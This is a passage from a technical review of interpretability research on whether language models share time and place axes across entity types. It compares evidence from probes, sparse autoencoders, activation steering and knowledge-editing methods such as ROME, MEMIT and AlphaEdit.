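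They then trained one compact model to produce the decoders for many relations. It had fewer than a million parameters and replaced 47 matrices with about 788 million entries in total. Its decoders were more accurate than ones estimated separately from eight examples each. For relations absent from its training, it generally succeeded only when a training relation was so similar that the two decoders were interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the model scored 0.96 on additions and subtractions that were not in its training data. Those relations are evenly spaced along a scale, unlike "capital of" and "food from".

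Whether a decoder works depends largely on the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that decoders for OLMo-3-7B matched the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for capital cities but 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They also built a general readout from the prompt "… is known for", without specifying the relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with decoder success. A shared year decoder may therefore work for wars, which people know partly by their dates, and fail for songs, even if both lie on the same axis.

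### Newer work on time and place

Researchers have since found ordered directions for several other temporal properties, but most of these studies do not compare entity types. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) used dates from 1990 to 2024, written in three formats and five languages. For each language, they measured how well linear probes recover the parts of a date, including the day, month and year, and compared the overall score with the model's accuracy on questions about dates. Across models, the two correlated at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.10 in Hausa, where models often split dates into unhelpful tokens. Because the probes were fitted separately for each language, the result does not show that the languages share an axis. Also, 35 years are very few points for a probe with thousands of weights,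 so its score means little unless some years are kept out of the fitting.

*The Other Mind* (2025) gave models about 500,000 pairs of years to compare and probed each layer for the distance between them. According to *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), early layers represent the years more as numbers, while later layers represent them by their distance from a reference year. Gupta and Shenk's own study used scenarios with time horizons from one day to 500 years. In seven models, the position along a short-term to long-term direction rose with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an average R² between 0.91 and 0.95. The study does not connect this scale for durations to the dates of people or songs.

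A string such as "1997" also contains the year that a probe has to predict, whereas "Bohemian Rhapsody" does not, so an axis for written years may partly be an axis for numbers. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identified a single direction in OLMo2-7B that affects whether the model writes in the past or future tense. In early layers, values taken from four-digit numbers that were not dates worked more than 90% of the time.

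Feuerstein and colleagues built time axes from a few early and late texts, and place axes from places at opposite ends of the map. For State of the Union speeches between 1988 and 2019, the axis from one commercial embedding model put the texts in nearly the right order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model scored 0.59. On daily news, the axis could order texts dated between those used to build it, but not texts dated outside that range. They conclude that the axis is local and follows the topics of its period. Each time axis covers only one kind of text. The place axes rank monuments, capes and other sites together, with a tau of 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude, but the researchers don't report separate scores for each type.

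*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) provides evidence against a simple common shift in time. It examines how a year in the prompt changes the activation for the entity a question asks about. If the year added the same offset to every entity, an offset estimated from other entities should reproduce this change. That offset reproduced between 21% and 26% of the change in three models and none in a fourth, so most of the change was specific to the entity. However, the year in this experiment was part of the question rather than a date belonging to the entity, so the entities' own dates could still share an axis.

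### Features found without labels

A probe is fitted to dates, so it can impose an order that the model does not use. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they are trained without date labels. These small networks learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The autoencoders that *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes have between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand features, of which only hundreds are active at once. If one feature were active for songs, people and headlines from the 1970s, the researcher's choice of labels could not be the cause.

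The most recent studies of this kind compare languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) summarises evidence that sentences with the same meaning have similar activations in the middle layers, and that very different languages share some grammatical features. But *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own script activates a largely different set of language-related autoencoder features.

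Features that carry over may have little to do with content. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave a numerical answer. The most consistent ones responded to the punctuation before the answer, to words such as "is" that introduce it, or to the start of a new step. Features shared by songs and people would need to be checked for the same problem, since both might activate a feature for names or titles.

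Failing to find a common feature in an autoencoder is not conclusive either. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent links between languages poorly, because they use most of their dictionary for patterns frequent in English. An autoencoder trained on many biographies and few song titles could miss a common time feature in the same way.

These autoencoders may also split a continuous axis for time or place into separate features, such as one for the 1960s and another for the 1970s, because their features cannot be negative and are mostly inactive. An autoencoder could learn the same features from a model that has only yes/no features for decades. Finding decade features common to people and songs would therefore be good evidence of sharing, but it would not show that the model has an axis.

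### What a high probe score can hide

Much of a probe's success may come from simple word associations. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text, so no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors for the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people who share a name, reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B's activations reached about 0.90 for the places and 0.82 for the same people's year of death.

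Most of that score requires only rough sorting of places. Barenholtz found that giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for one set of static embeddings. After Barenholtz removed everything that could be predicted from the country, a new probe on Llama reached 0.55. So the model does contain some information about where places lie within a country, but the usual probe recovers little of it.

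Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations contain a timeline. They assume that how often two words appear together depends only on the gap in time between them, and prove that embeddings learned from such data vary in waves along the timeline. The slowest waves separate early from late, faster ones add detail, and a linear probe can combine them to recover the year. The months still form a circle even if every sentence that mentions two of them is deleted, because many other words also vary with the season.

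The same mechanism could align songs with politicians, because both would appear near the vocabulary of their period even if no text mentioned them together. This makes a shared axis more plausible, but the axis may then track a period's vocabulary more than its dates. Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on held-out entity types, so we don't yet know how much of the transfer from cities to landmarks depends on anything the language model adds.

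A probe can partly predict location even from an untrained network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a model trained on random walks through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and fitted a probe on 80% of the intersections. On the rest, R² was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. With the same architecture and random weights, it was still about 0.53 for latitude. A likely reason is that routes through neighbouring intersections share many starts and destinations, so their averages are similar before any training. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned locations, and the relevant figure is the gain over the untrained network.

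Several controls can narrow down what a score means:

- An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much the inputs and the averaging contribute.
- Static embeddings of the same names show how much comes from word associations.
- Country or century averages show how much comes from rough sorting.
- A probe restricted to the few directions along which activations vary most has far fewer weights with which to memorise examples. Gurnee and Tegmark found that such probes recover the order of dates and places well before they recover the exact values.

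A stricter test of a shared time axis would fit a probe only on people, evaluate it on songs from a decade missing from the fitting data, and compare the result with those from static embeddings and an untrained network.

None of these controls can show that the model uses the axis. Beckmann and colleagues read coordinates almost perfectly from their Manhattan model, but did not show that the model uses them to choose a turn. When they changed its activations, they found that it uses a separate direction for each intersection, along with a compass that points towards the destination.

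## Intervention evidence: what else moves when activations are shifted along an axis

Researchers test whether a model uses an axis by shifting its activations along that axis while it runs and checking whether its answers change. They can also measure how much two properties share an axis by shifting activations along a direction found for one property and asking the model about the other.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

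Heinzerling and Inui, who ran both experiments, sampled 1,000 well-known entities for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each entity they asked a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the model's numerical answer and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted directions that track what the model will output.

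They then applied partial least squares, which finds the direction along which activations and answers vary together most strongly, removes what that direction explains, and repeats the search on the remainder. In Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven such directions predicted the birth years with an R² of 0.91.

The last step is the intervention, which Heinzerling and Inui call directed activation patching. Ordinary patching replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. Here they edited the activation along a single direction *u*:

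*h′ = h + α·u*

They varied *α* in 80 steps over the range that occurs in real activations. Later layers sometimes undo a change made at a single point, so they made the same push at five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. Without a push, the model correctly answers that Popper was born in 1902. Pushes along the fifth birth-year direction gave these answers:

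| Push, as a share of the maximum | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth given | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 |

The model's answers change in the right order, but equal shifts do not produce equal changes. The first direction, which partial least squares ranks highest, did worse than the fifth. Moderate backward shifts along the first direction gave the year 1619, and a stronger one gave 1888. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answer rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model jumps to numbers common in its training data, here the populations of China and of the Earth.

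They scored each series of pushes by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pushes and the answers. A score of 1 means that larger pushes always go with larger answers, and 0 means no trend. Popper's answers in the table come from a series that scored 0.98. Birth years averaged 0.84 over 100 people they had not used to find the directions. Elevation scored 0.88 even though partial least squares had predicted it poorly, with an R² of 0.43, so pushes can shift a property in a consistent order even when it is hard to read from the activations.

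### Side effects on other properties

To measure side effects, Heinzerling and Inui shifted activations along the direction for one property while asking the model about another. They tested every pair among nine properties, the original six and three more.

| Model | Mean correlation, targeted property | Mean correlation, other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

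In the 13B model, pushes along the birth-year direction moved death years with a correlation of 0.68.

These figures measure how consistently the other answers moved, not how far. If a push that makes a person 100 years younger also raises a town's elevation from 360 to 361 metres, and smaller pushes raise it by less, the side effect would score a perfect 1. The results for the 7B model therefore support predictions of a side effect's direction, but not its size. They do not mean that other properties moved about 80% as far as the targeted one.

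Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model has a generic small-to-large direction, which later layers turn into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. The 13B model, where the effects and side effects of shifting activations differ more, may combine a generic direction with separate ones for each property. If the models do use a generic direction, an edit meant to change a person's birth year could also change the model's answer about a city's population, and a time axis alone would not be enough to predict side effects.

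Some properties are also correlated in the real world. People born later tend to die later, high places tend to have small populations, and more people live in the northern hemisphere. A model that moves Popper's death year along with his birth year may simply be producing a plausible lifespan. These correlations cannot easily explain the whole average, though, because 16 of the 30 ordered pairs among the six original properties cross between people and places, and people's birth years have no obvious connection with the elevations of towns. A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with random directions of the same length, which would show how much of the side effect any strong push produces.

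Takagi and colleagues followed up on this result with probes, using partial correlations to remove the overlap that comes from real links between the properties. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on the year people began their working life still predicted their birth year, with a partial correlation above 0.4, and did worse on its own property, at under 0.2. The birth-year probe was much less predictive of the year people began working. The weaker property's representation seems to depend partly on that of the better-known one, so an intervention might have a larger side effect in one direction than in the other. Across all pairs of properties, though, the probes had an average correlation of only 0.25 with properties they were not fitted on, against 0.82 with their own. That difference would be much smaller if the model represented all magnitudes along one line.

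Their other experiment fits the idea of a generic direction better. When a prompt contained example questions with large numerical answers, the model's next answer tended to be too large, and its activations shifted in the same direction. The effect was stronger in smaller models, which is consistent with the difference between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

Written quantities provide evidence against a fully generic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that equal amounts in different units had less similar activations than unequal amounts in the same unit. It also found that changing the magnitude directions in early layers affected answers, but changing them in the layers where they were most orderly did not. Testing only those layers would therefore have suggested that the model does not use these directions.

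Rank correlation is also a lenient measure. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of numbers across modalities and arithmetic operations, instead counts how often the model writes the complete target number after an intervention. By this measure, 11 wave-like directions that earlier work had identified for arithmetic recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Directions that work in one model may capture only a small part of what another model uses.

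### Time neurons and places

Gurnee and Tegmark got a narrower but cleaner result by changing a time neuron in Llama-2-7b. The neuron's activity has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", fixed the neuron at a series of values, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next digits. The most likely decade changed for a song, a film and a book. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as controls.

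The same unit therefore affects the readout for three entity types. But the test used only one example of each type, all three types come from the same dataset, and the prompt fixed the century. The experiment did not include a person's death or a headline, so it does not show that the timelines the probes left unconnected are linked.

Gurnee and Tegmark also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron that tracks location, the ten worst-affected passages were all about climate, such as a town's climate classification or its temperature in January. A place axis can therefore affect answers that mention no coordinates, and checking only latitudes after changing this neuron would miss the errors.

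Shifting a city's activations along latitude and longitude directions can also affect how well a model names the city's country. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues did this. Pushing the activations away from the correct coordinates made the model much worse at naming the country, while pushing them towards the correct coordinates improved its answers slightly. Damage from the push might explain the worse answers, but random damage would not produce the improvement.

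*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) found a weaker effect for latitude. The researchers had the model compare two entities, shifted the activation for one of them along directions from partial least squares, and counted how often the answer flipped. For latitude, these directions flipped the answer not much more often than random ones. A model may use the same information to name a country but largely ignore it when comparing latitudes.

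Steering can also work better toward one end of an axis than toward the other. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) steered a small Llama model's answers about where one object stands relative to another. They made 100 attempts for each relation. All succeeded for "above", "below" and "left", compared with 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The clearest example is "in front" and "behind", if they are opposite ends of one axis. The researchers added the vector just before the model named the relation, so it may have directly made a word such as "above" more likely, without moving any object in an internal layout.

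### Steering towards a historical era

The interventions so far change the date or place of a named entity. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to move a model's whole output into another period. They divided English into Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern, and used similar periods for Chinese.

An and colleagues build their simplest vectors from the model's own writing. The model is told to perform 15 tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining how to treat a fever, first as someone from a given era and then as a modern writer. The era vector is the average activation for the era minus the average for the modern writer. A second version mixes in activations from real historical texts. A third fits a smooth curve through the era vectors, which gives intermediate points such as one halfway between Old and Middle, and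 a fourth fits the curve to the mixed vectors. To steer the model, they add a vector with 5% to 15% of the length of the current activation.

They then asked questions such as "Who are famous philosophers?" and "What were major inventions?" The future-leakage rate is the share of people and things named in the answers that belong to a later era than the target. If the target is the Old era, Kant and the iPhone both count as leaks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across samples, and lower rates are better.

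| Model | Simple vectors | Curve through mixed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.338 ± 0.357 | 0.260 ± 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.370 ± 0.279 | 0.356 ± 0.291 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.187 ± 0.237 | 0.420 ± 0.386 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.260 ± 0.201 | 0.449 ± 0.320 |

An and colleagues emphasise the base model, where the curve reduced leakage by 0.078. The spread is about four times as large, so the curve could easily do worse on any one question. Simple vectors worked much better in Llama and Gemma. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the best method was the mixed vectors without a curve, at 0.299. They suggest that instruction tuning makes the representation of time straighter, but the results could equally mean that no method is generally better.

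Lower leakage may also partly reflect shorter or vaguer answers. An and colleagues report a precision rate, the share of named things that fit the era. Everything named either fits or leaks, so precision and leakage should add up to 1. In the base model they add up to 0.70 for simple vectors and 0.87 for the curve, probably because answers that named nothing datable count as zero on both. If so, leakage among the things actually named would be roughly 0.48 for simple vectors and 0.30 for the curve. The curve would still leak less, but both rates would be higher than the published ones.

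When Gupta and Shenk steered time horizons, curved paths rarely produced more natural model states than straight ones. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the difference was never larger than numerical noise, and only three combinations favoured the curve, one of them strongly. Gupta and Shenk did not study how the steering changed the generated text.

### Separating period from style

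An era vector might make a model write "thou" and "hath" without changing what it treats as known. To test this, An and colleagues took sentences that express the same meaning in the language of different periods, found the main directions along which they differ, and removed those directions from the era vectors.

Removing the style directions slightly reduced leakage with the curve in the base Qwen model, from 0.193 to 0.169 on a set of questions about modern concepts, so the effect did not depend on those directions. But removal increased leakage for the Old era in Qwen and for every method in Gemma, for example from 0.186 to 0.245 with simple vectors. An and colleagues conclude that current models do not fully separate a text's period from its style. The removal procedure takes out only the dominant linear differences, so some style probably remained in the vectors. The simple vectors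 also come from instructions to play a part, so they may encode "write as a medieval person" more than any date.

The vectors encode a language as well as a period. When An and colleagues added an Old English vector to a Chinese prompt, the model answered in Old English. An Old Chinese vector made it answer an English prompt in classical Chinese.

They also rotated the English vectors to match the Chinese ones before using them. In the base model, the curve's leakage rate was then 0.196, compared with 0.701 for simple vectors. The curve's precision rate was only 0.371, so a large share of the answers may not have named anything datable. In Gemma, the rotated curve's leakage rate was 0.542.

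The rotation weakens the claim that the two languages share a timeline. In 5,120 dimensions, a rotation can turn any three vectors into any other three with the same lengths and pairwise angles. If the rotated English vectors closely match the Chinese ones, steering with them is almost the same as steering with the Chinese vectors. A better test would fit the rotation on two eras and steer towards the third.

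### How well directions transfer

None of these studies runs the most direct test of a shared time axis, which would be to fit a direction on people's death years alone and then shift the activations for songs along it. Fitting on people alone matters because a direction fitted on both people and songs could again be the sum of two separate axes.

The closest test is in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, where a year offset estimated from some entities carried over poorly to others. The paper uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Copying the activation for the player's name from one prompt to the other raised the score of the first prompt's answer, lowered the score of the second's, and barely affected answers for other years. Information about the year also reaches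 the last token of the prompt directly from the text, and shifting only the name's activation would not affect this second route.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) tested features specific to the years 2020 to 2024, using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP block. Amplifying about 40 features for a year changed probabilities by only 0.002 to 0.011, while removing features had a more reliable effect. The paper suggests that the model stores the current date redundantly, so amplifying one part of it does not override the rest. If shifting activations along an axis has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the axis.

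Steering vectors for other properties are also unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Vectors that worked on average often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual questions. Braun also summarises earlier work by Tan and colleagues, in which vectors often transferred poorly to changed prompts. Braun's vectors were more reliable when the pairs of examples used to build them differed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the resulting vector. Both predictors would be easy to compute for people and songs before any steering.

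Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, though. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue that had influenced their answer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors for different cues had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, far above chance. Yet a vector from one dataset worked on other datasets even though it was not aligned with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned but had no effect. So a high cosine between the time directions for people and songs would not establish that a shift that works on one type also works on the other.

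Successfully steering a model along an axis does not show that the axis is unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added a perpendicular component to steering vectors and compared the outputs with those from the original vectors. The differences were mostly small, even when the topic or genre of the prompts changed. Many directions can have nearly the same effect, so two researchers could find different time axes that both work.

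*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures side effects in a way that future tests could borrow. It builds a vector to change one concept into another, and also applies that vector to inputs about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's method scored 0.56 for the intended change and spoiled 21% of the unrelated answers. A simpler method, averaging the inputs, spoiled 6% but scored only 0.16 for the intended change. A comparable test for dates would report the shift in years for people, songs and headlines, and the share of undated facts that the same edit spoils.

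### What steering cannot show

Steering leaves the weights as they were, so it tests the readout and not learning. For a small push of size *α* along a direction *u*, the answer to a question *x* changes by about

*α × (r(x)·u)*

where *r(x)* is the same quantity as in the formula for weight changes, the direction that raises the answer fastest. If the same push moves people by 10 years and songs by 5, both readouts depend on the direction, and the one for songs depends on it half as much. But that formula also contains the keys, and steering bypasses them, because the researcher adds the push to each activation directly.

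Steering measures one quantity that probes don't, the scale of the readout. In the toy model with a position *b* and a readout *v*, the years gained per unit of push measure *v*, and the activations give *b*. In a real network, the correction would also change many other weights, so these measurements would be only a rough guide to how much of the correction could reach other entities.

The size of the shift also matters. Heinzerling and Inui moved activations across the whole range found in their data, while an edit or a training step may move them only slightly. Large shifts can produce combinations that no ordinary prompt would, such as a philosopher whose date has changed but whose other features all still fit the early twentieth century. If the answer changes under these conditions, this shows that the later layers can respond to the axis, but not that they rely on it for ordinary prompts.

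## Knowledge-editing evidence: which other facts change after one is rewritten

Unlike steering, a knowledge edit changes the weights, so the keys help determine which other facts change. Editing experiments therefore come closer to testing the first forecast, that moving one person's date will also move the dates of songs and headlines. However, they mostly measure whether other facts stay intact after an edit, and provide little evidence about which way a date moves.

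### From ROME to AlphaEdit

Most current editing methods first locate a fact in the model and then change the weights there. They locate it with causal tracing, which Baser and colleagues describe as three kinds of run. In the first, the model completes a sentence normally, such as one about Carl Sagan's death. In the second, the researcher adds noise to the tokens of the name, which usually makes the answer wrong. In the third, the researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time resetting one activation to its value from the normal run. The resets that do most to restore the right answer are usually in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the name.

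ROME edits one of these blocks. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, set out the calculation that it and its successors use. To move Sagan's death from 1996 to 1946, an editor would take three steps:

1. Run the model on "Carl Sagan" after various opening words, record the input to the block's second weight matrix *W* at the last token, and average the results. This average is the key *k*.
2. Add a trial vector to the activation at that token, and adjust it until the model gives 1946 as the year of death. Penalties keep the vector short and keep the model's continuation of "Carl Sagan is a" close to what it was. The result gives the wanted value.
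3. Change *W* so that the key produces the wanted value.

With whitening added to the simple formula for a lookup given earlier, the new matrix is

*W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

as Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give it in slightly different notation. As before, *δ* is the wanted value minus the present one. The matrix *C*, which does the whitening, records how keys vary over a large sample of text.

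MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, five of them in Llama 3 8B. It puts the keys side by side in a matrix *K* and the differences between wanted and present values in a matrix *R*. The change to each layer is

*Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹*

A larger *C* keeps the outputs for old keys closer to their original values, but the outputs for the new facts match their targets less exactly.

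AlphaEdit tries to protect old facts completely. It collects the keys of a large body of existing knowledge, finds the directions that these keys hardly use, and confines the change to those directions. If *P* is the projection onto them, the change is

*Δ = RKᵀP(K₀K₀ᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹*

where *K₀* holds the keys of earlier edits and *I*, the identity matrix, keeps the change small. For a protected key, *Δ* adds almost nothing to the output. If the key for "Bohemian Rhapsody" is among those protected, an edit to Sagan should leave the song's date alone even if the two share a time axis and a readout. The same model can therefore call for one forecast under ROME and another under AlphaEdit.

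The protection works less well in practice. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, then tested it on neighbouring facts that it had known and that should not have changed. The model still answered 31.0% of these correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, and 28.2% after editing with MEMIT.

### Spread through what all names have in common

Park and colleagues traced much of this damage to the keys. They collected the keys of 10,000 entities and, for Llama 3, selected the strongest directions, which together account for about 40% of the keys' combined squared length. Keys of different entities are similar along these directions, which presumably carry information such as "this is a proper noun". They then measured how much of an edit's effect passes through this shared part of the keys.

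The common part of the key accounted for 46% of AlphaEdit's effect on the edited fact and 81% of its effect on neighbouring facts. For MEMIT, the figures were 28% and 68%. When Park and colleagues removed the common part from the key before editing, the share of neighbouring facts that remained unchanged rose from 31.0% to 74.7%. However, the share of cases in which the edit carried over to paraphrases of the edited sentence fell from 88.7% to 77.9%.

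In the toy model with an entry of 1 in every activation, a correction to one person changed every song, even without a common time axis. The experiment on a real model shows that edits spread by the same route, and that blocking this route prevents much of the spread. However, Park and colleagues did not check what else the common directions contain. They could partly encode dates, since the keys still vary somewhat along them.

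Their results also show that much of the damage is loss of the old fact. On a looser test, a neighbouring fact passes if its old answer remains more probable than the edit's new answer. After AlphaEdit, 72.7% of these facts in Llama 3 passed, although the model produced the right answer for only 31.0%. So for at least four facts in ten, the model gave a wrong answer even though the old answer remained more probable than the edit's new one. The model can lose a date this way without moving it along an axis.

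### What RippleEdits tests

RippleEdits is the most widely used benchmark for ripple effects. Four of its six categories test whether the model has updated facts that should follow from the edit, and the other two test whether it has kept facts that should not change. Qin and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Park and colleagues report the scores below for 100 edits to facts about well-known entities, each made on its own.

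| Category | Example of what it tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | If A becomes B's sibling, B is also A's sibling | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | The currency of DiCaprio's country is now the Syrian pound | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | The lead actor of a film he starred in is now Syrian | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
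| Subject aliasing | "Leo DiCaprio" is Syrian too | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | A person who gains a sibling keeps the existing ones | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | DiCaprio's mother is the same person as before | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

SUIT is Park and colleagues' own method, which removes the common part of the key and restricts the change in value. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 suggest that some categories contained few usable questions. Still, the newer methods clearly preserve more than MEMIT does, but even they rarely get logical consequences right.

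In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that edits spread more, both to facts that should change and to facts that should not. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, again one edit at a time, using edits from RippleEdits and their own sets of neighbouring facts. On average, 63% of the facts that should have followed the edit did so, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same changed from right to wrong. AlphaEdit was the worst of the five at preserving facts, with 71% changed, despite its perfect preservation score above, which suggests that results depend heavily on which neighbouring facts are tested.

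Other RippleEdits scores are higher because the neighbouring facts were also edited directly. This was the case for every method in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, where AlphaEdit reaches 60.5% on logical generalization in Llama 3. That score therefore does not show how far a single edit spreads on its own.

All six categories cover facts linked to the edited person or to the new answer. They leave out songs unrelated to Sagan, so an edit could change the model's dates for all of those songs without lowering its score. To predict such effects, researchers have measured overlap inside the model.

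### Gradient similarity

Qin and colleagues tested the gradient cosine, the quantity the first-order rule suggests. For each pair of facts, such as DiCaprio's citizenship and his language, they computed the cosine between the gradients of the two original answers' probabilities. They then used ROME or MEMIT to change his citizenship in GPT-2 XL or Llama 2 7B to that of an Arabic-speaking country, and checked whether the model now gave Arabic as his language.

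Qin and colleagues scored the result in three ways: the number of 50 sampled answers that contained the right answer, the gain in the right answer's log-probability, and that gain divided by the gain for the edited fact. The correlation with gradient similarity reached 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each cluster.

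For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation. This is a serious limitation here, because an edit about Sagan should leave facts about songs and headlines unchanged. One possible reason is that the gradients cover all the weights in the model, while ROME changes a single matrix, so overlap in the other matrices does not affect the result. Huang and colleagues removed most of this mismatch by using only the gradients of the edited layer. Even so, gradient similarity was only weakly linked to damage, although it was linked to wanted propagation for most editing methods.

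High gradient similarity also doesn't show whether a change makes sense. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose almost in proportion. A model that uses the same weights for a statement and its negation will update both, even though they contradict each other.

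Another common error is repeating the new answer where it doesn't belong, such as answering "Syria" when asked for DiCaprio's language. Qin and colleagues found that the edit's gradient was more similar to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for the correct answer, "Arabic". Editing a date could cause the same error. For example, changing Sagan's year of death to 1946 could make the model more likely to give 1946 as the release year of a 1975 song. The average predicted release year would then move earlier, but only because the model had copied a year. A shift along a time axis should instead make years such as 1970 more likely.

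### Activation similarity

Baser and colleagues use CLaRE, a measure that takes less compute and needs no gradients. It is the cosine between two facts' activations, each taken at the last token of the name in the fact. They take the activations from the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for facts, about a third of the way through the model.

For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and a control fact to check afterwards. They made the edits with five methods. For each control fact, they measured the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer and the output shift, which is the distance between the model's scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation across the five methods.

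| Model | CLaRE, answer probability | Gradient similarity, answer probability | CLaRE, output shift | Gradient similarity, output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

CLaRE does better in every comparison, but both outcomes measure only the size of a change, not its direction. A song whose date moves ten years earlier can count the same as one whose date moves ten years later, and an answer that becomes more certain counts the same as one that becomes less certain. An editor can therefore use CLaRE to choose which facts to recheck, but not to predict what the errors will be.

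Baser and colleagues probably raised the correlations by using a trial run with AlphaEdit to pick pairs that covered a wide range of output shifts. Across their collection of 11,427 facts, most pairs have a cosine between 0.2 and 0.6, and they report that edits have little effect below about 0.7. In a random sample, most differences between control facts would therefore be small and hard to rank.

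The correlations with the output shift for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. They are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results, but 0.62 to 0.71 for the same layer in a layer-by-layer analysis described as using the same pairs. Even the lower correlations exceed those for gradient similarity.

A more basic problem is that prompt wording can influence the activation at the name. The facts come in 212 sentence patterns, many of which put words before the name, such as "The official language of". The facts about Germany's and Poland's official languages had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Llama 3, which could reflect what the model knows about the two countries, the identical wording, or both. Baser and colleagues report no control for this. Analyzing pairs that share a sentence pattern separately from pairs that don't would distinguish the two explanations.

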